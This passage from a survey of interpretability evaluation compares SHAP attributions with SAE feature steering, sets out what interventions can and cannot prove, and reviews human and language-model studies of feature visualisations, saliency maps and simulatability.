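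These percentages don't include the causes of attention, because the method holds attention fixed. For example, if a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt".

Anthropic has since released software for making such graphs on open models. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers at five organisations.

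### SHAP scores compared with steering

Interventions can also test attributions to sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used an SAE with 32,768 features on one layer of GPT-2 Small. They trained two probes, one linear and one with a hidden layer, to classify film reviews as positive or negative from these features. They then used SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input to score how much each feature contributed to a probe's answer.

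For comparison, the researchers steered 116 fairly common features, one at a time, by raising each feature's activation at the last token. They measured the change in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table gives rank correlations between the attributions and these effects. An asterisk marks the ones that remained significant after correction for multiple tests:

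| Probe | Attribution | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Linear | Probe weights | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Hidden layer | SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Hidden layer | Integrated Gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Hidden layer | Gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

For the linear probe, the three attribution methods are mathematically identical. For the other probe, they agreed with each other (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) much more than with the steering effects. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right.

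The lack of agreement on direction is less serious than it looks. For the linear probe, a feature's average SHAP score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its mean activation in the test texts and its mean in 100 background texts. Both groups are random samples from the same dataset, so the difference should be close to zero and its sign is largely due to chance. The probe weights don't have this problem. For the same probe, counting only active features, the SHAP scores for individual sentences had a correlation of 0.14 with the direction of the effect of removing a feature, compared with −0.31 for the averages.

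The attributions also explain the probe's output, while steering measures effects on GPT-2's output. A probe can rely on features that GPT-2 barely uses to predict the next word, and then even a perfect explanation of the probe would not match the steering results.

In another test, the researchers edited sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. When they added a positive or negative clause, SHAP distinguished the features that had changed from random ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79. When they deleted the only emotional word in a sentence, the AUROC was 0.52, close to chance. The researchers suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Another possible reason is that a feature switched off by the deletion has little activity left to explain.

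### What an intervention can prove

If changing one activation changes the output, the output depends on that activation, at least for that input and that size of change. Correlation can't establish this dependence. In the earlier linear example, the suppressor x₂ affects the output without correlating with it, while an unused copy of y would correlate with the output perfectly.

This kind of proof applies only to the network. Sarpong and Commey warn against treating attributions as causal effects in the world without assumptions about how the data arose. Even directly changing a credit model's income input shows only how the model treats income. It doesn't show the effect of a real pay rise, which might also change the applicant's savings and debts.

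Interventions can also give a misleading picture of the network. Steering one feature may affect others whose directions overlap with it. In the two-unit example of superposition, moving the activations by 1 along the "cat" direction lowers the reading for "car" by 0.5, so the change in "car" might be what altered the output. An intervention may also give a feature a value it never has in normal use. Ameisen and colleagues suppress features by setting them to the negative of their usual activation, although a transcoder feature is never negative without intervention. The effect is real, but its size may differ from that of switching the feature off.

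If changing an activation has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the activation is unimportant, because something else may take over its role. In the photograph of the cat, deleting only the left ear doesn't change the score, although the left ear is enough to raise the score when the right ear is missing. Deleting both ears would reveal this, but testing every pair of even 116 features would take 6,670 tests.

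## Experiments with people

An intervention can show that a network depends on an activation, but it cannot show whether an explanation of that activation would help anyone. To test this, researchers show people an explanation and ask them to predict what the network will do or to judge whether the network is faulty. The results mean little without a baseline, because people can often guess well with no explanation.

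Simulatability, the usual measure of prediction, is the share of the network's answers, right or wrong, that people predict. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tested explanations of a bird classifier, distinguishes this from the share of birds that people identify correctly. A participant may recognise the bird but fail to predict that the network will misidentify it.

### Telling strong activations from weak ones

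In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether optimised images help people predict activations in the middle of a network. They studied Inception-V1 and made the optimised images with the method from *Feature Visualization*. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it very little, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. One photograph came from the top of the channel's activation range and the other from the bottom.

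With synthetic reference images, the ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With real photographs as references, they reached 92% and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. Without references, they were close to chance. A second experiment with 23 people varied the number of references:

| References | Synthetic | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating image | 64% | 73% |
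| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating images | 72% | 91% |

Experts did no better than lay people. Channels the researchers picked because they looked easy to interpret gave only slightly better results than randomly chosen ones.

The photographs may have had an advantage because the images participants judged were also photographs, so participants could match them by general appearance. If a channel responds to fins, and most fins appear under water, participants could often answer correctly by choosing the bluer picture. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to understand how networks treat natural images. That is a fair reason to use the task as a test of prediction, but a participant can succeed at it without knowing what activates the channel.

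### Covering part of an image

Advocates of feature visualisation claim an advantage on this point, because an optimised image is supposed to isolate what activates a unit. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took photographs that strongly activated a channel and made two copies of each, both with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. One copy had the square where it reduced the activation most, and the other had it where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more.

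The experiment involved 323 crowd workers. Those who saw no references were right 60% of the time, and those who saw synthetic images were right 67%. Accuracy was 66% or 67% with photographs, with a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. Ignoring the references and always choosing the copy whose covered area had less contrast gave the right answer 63% of the time.

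Careless answers probably don't explain the small differences, since two of the researchers did the task themselves and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher. A large advantage for synthetic images is unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a small one, because a fixed-size square may cover only part of the relevant feature and the margins of error were about 3 to 5 points.

### Larger and newer networks

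Larger networks might be easier to understand, because they have more units and so less need to represent several features with a single unit. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this in nine networks. They used Borowski's task and collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet (also called Inception-V1), with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

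Neither kind of scale made the networks easier to interpret. With photographs as references, participants were about 80% accurate for all the networks, and none was more interpretable than GoogLeNet, the oldest. Photographs helped participants more than synthetic images did in every case.

Even 80% accuracy overstates how well people understood the units, because the two test photographs had the most extreme activations in the dataset. For two of the networks, the researchers repeated the test with photographs from the 99th percentile of activations. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs as references, and almost to chance with synthetic images. People who can recognise what activates a unit most strongly may therefore know little about its ordinary behaviour, which is consistent with the theorems of Geirhos and colleagues.

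Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another reason to distrust these scores. Participants could use the weakly activating references to choose by elimination. When Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32. The 2023 study had scored these networks at 83% and 80%, so ViT-B/32 exceeded its baseline by more than ResNet-50 did.

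Their own task offers no alternative to eliminate. Participants studied a sparse autoencoder feature through a synthetic image, nine photographs and their heat maps, then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. Others described the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The study analysed answers from 377 people about six vision transformers. Two had trained on labelled images, and four were foundation models, which are trained on broad data for many uses:

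| Network | Clicking score (chance is 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All four foundation models did worse than ViT-B, which is the same size. People were most confident about DINOv2, although they located its features least accurately and agreed least on what those features were. Features active in a small area were easier to interpret. Performance on standard vision tasks didn't predict the scores, but six networks are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

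Colin and colleagues used another attribution method, RISE, to determine the correct place to click. RISE covers an image with random masks and measures the effect. A high score therefore means that people agreed with RISE, which may be wrong about the network. Rescoring the clicks with a second method gave broadly the same order.

### Finding faulty models with saliency maps

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw photographs, the model's answers and saliency maps. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are some of the median ratings:

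| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants firmly rejected the model trained with wrong labels, mostly because of its wrong answers rather than the maps. They gave the same reason for rejecting a model with a randomised last layer and one applied to unfamiliar breeds. For the model that relied on the background, most said that the map did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. In a separate test on birds and dogs, the maps highlighted the misleading background. A map can therefore contain the evidence without leading people to a firm conclusion. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may depend more on the maps when they can't judge the answers themselves.

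In a larger study, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, included a control group that saw only the model's answers. They warned some of the 200 participants that the model might rely on an irrelevant cue and told the others nothing. The explanations were SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores for concepts, or the training images with the most influence on an answer. The median ratings, on the same scale, were:

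| Participants saw | Normal, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Normal, warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and the TCAV scores rejected the faulty model. Even TCAV can only test for a cue that someone has already thought of. The researchers conclude that the methods are ineffective when the cue is unknown. That may be slightly too harsh, because even without a warning, the median rating with SmoothGrad or TCAV was one point lower for the faulty model than for the normal one, while the control group's median was the same for both. A rating of 3 might prompt someone to investigate, though it isn't a detection.

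The maps themselves caused some of the difficulty. When the researchers added a hospital's tag to X-rays, the maps highlighted it even for a network that did not use it. On X-rays without the tag, the maps gave little sign that a faulty network had learned to rely on it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may still be effective for detecting unknown cues. But a detectable difference between explanations helps a person only if they notice it and know what it means.

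Saliency maps may not help software much more than they help people. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested two networks on X-rays from the hospital that supplied the training data and from two other sites. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on a relevant part of the chest, and used this to predict whether the network's answer was wrong. Adding the measure to a detector based on the network's confidence never raised the area under the detector's curve by more than 0.011. For one network, the relationship between the measure and correct answers reversed between hospitals.

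### Language models as substitutes

Experiments with people are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. Many researchers now use a language model instead of human participants to predict the network's answers or rate the explanations.

For prediction, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* trains a second model to imitate the first, once with explanations and once without:

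simulatability gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without them

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses GPT-5-mini instead of people to predict how another model will answer altered questions. It justifies the substitution by citing a positive correlation between such scores and people's ratings of usefulness. Naming the most influential sentence helped more than other attribution-based explanations, and a plain template helped more than fluent prose. The second finding is useful because people tend to find fluent prose convincing.

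Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found a serious weakness in this approach. In their experiments, language models were shown examples of a text classifier's answers, with or without explanations, and then predicted its answers to new texts. The classifier got half of the new texts wrong, so a language model that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. But on several datasets, language models given only the task description and the class names scored above 0.7, so they must have predicted at least 40% of the classifier's errors without any information about the classifier.

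Explanations added little. In one task, the classifier used biographies to distinguish between dentists, physicians and surgeons. One method explained "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", and another linked it to "professor" and "faculty". Both methods received an average score of 0.712. Three of the four language models made small gains from explanations, while the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, did worse with them. The gains were clearest on a difficult task with easily confused emotions, where prior knowledge was less helpful.

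Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0" prevents this shortcut but creates another. Poché and colleagues tried an explanation that simply named the hidden class, for example by linking Class_0 to "surgeon". It beat every real method, although it contained nothing about how the classifier worked. They recommend including this baseline in any test that hides the class names, and choosing more examples that the classifier gets wrong. Their language models had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger models might make better use of explanations. But stronger models also know more about the tasks, which could make the first shortcut worse.

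People's ratings of explanations measure plausibility, because the raters can't check an explanation against the network. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), for example, 65 graduate students rated whether saliency maps gave them enough information to understand a decision and whether they trusted the classification. A language model used as a rater has the same limitation, and its ratings can also differ from people's. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025) found significant differences in some settings and concluded that language models cannot yet fully replace human judges. *XAI-Arena* (2026), which proposes a language model as judge, notes that results can depend on the wording of the prompt and the choice of model.

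Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested fourteen models that process both images and text as substitute participants, for five purposes such as improving a model. They expect the approach to complement user studies, not replace them. That seems right, because researchers can use a language model to compare many explanations cheaply and check whether they contain information a capable reader could use, but not to find out whether a person would use it. For example, the quality testers judged classifiers by their answers and largely ignored the maps, and a language model might not do the same.

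### Why useful explanations can be unfaithful

Suppose a network answers "dog" whenever it detects grass, and nearly every photograph of a dog contains grass. Someone who wrongly believes that the network recognises dogs will still predict almost all of its answers. The mistake becomes apparent only when a photograph shows an empty lawn or a dog on a sofa. An unfaithful explanation can therefore score well in tests on ordinary photographs, particularly if it agrees with what people already expect.

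Faithful explanations also often fail to help people predict a network's answers. For example, a complete list of the network's weights is perfectly faithful, but hardly anyone could use it to predict an answer.

The most helpful explanation also depends on the task. In the earlier linear example, someone who knows the filter, (1, −1), can calculate the output exactly, while someone who knows only the pattern, (1, 0), has to guess it from x₁. But someone looking for the signal in the data needs the pattern.

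People and language models can use prior knowledge to predict a model's behavior, so a correct prediction may not depend on the explanation they were given. This is a problem for the view, mentioned in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), that simulatability is a special case of faithfulness in which a person or a language model makes the predictions. That view would be reasonable if the explanation were the predictor's only source of information.

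To measure how much faithfulness contributes, an experimenter has to vary it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) does this with a simulated time-series classifier whose decisive time points are known. Four groups of participants learn to predict the classifier's answers from heat maps. The groups differ only in how much their heat maps overlap with the decisive points, which is 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. The classes are called A and B, so participants can't rely on knowing what they mean.
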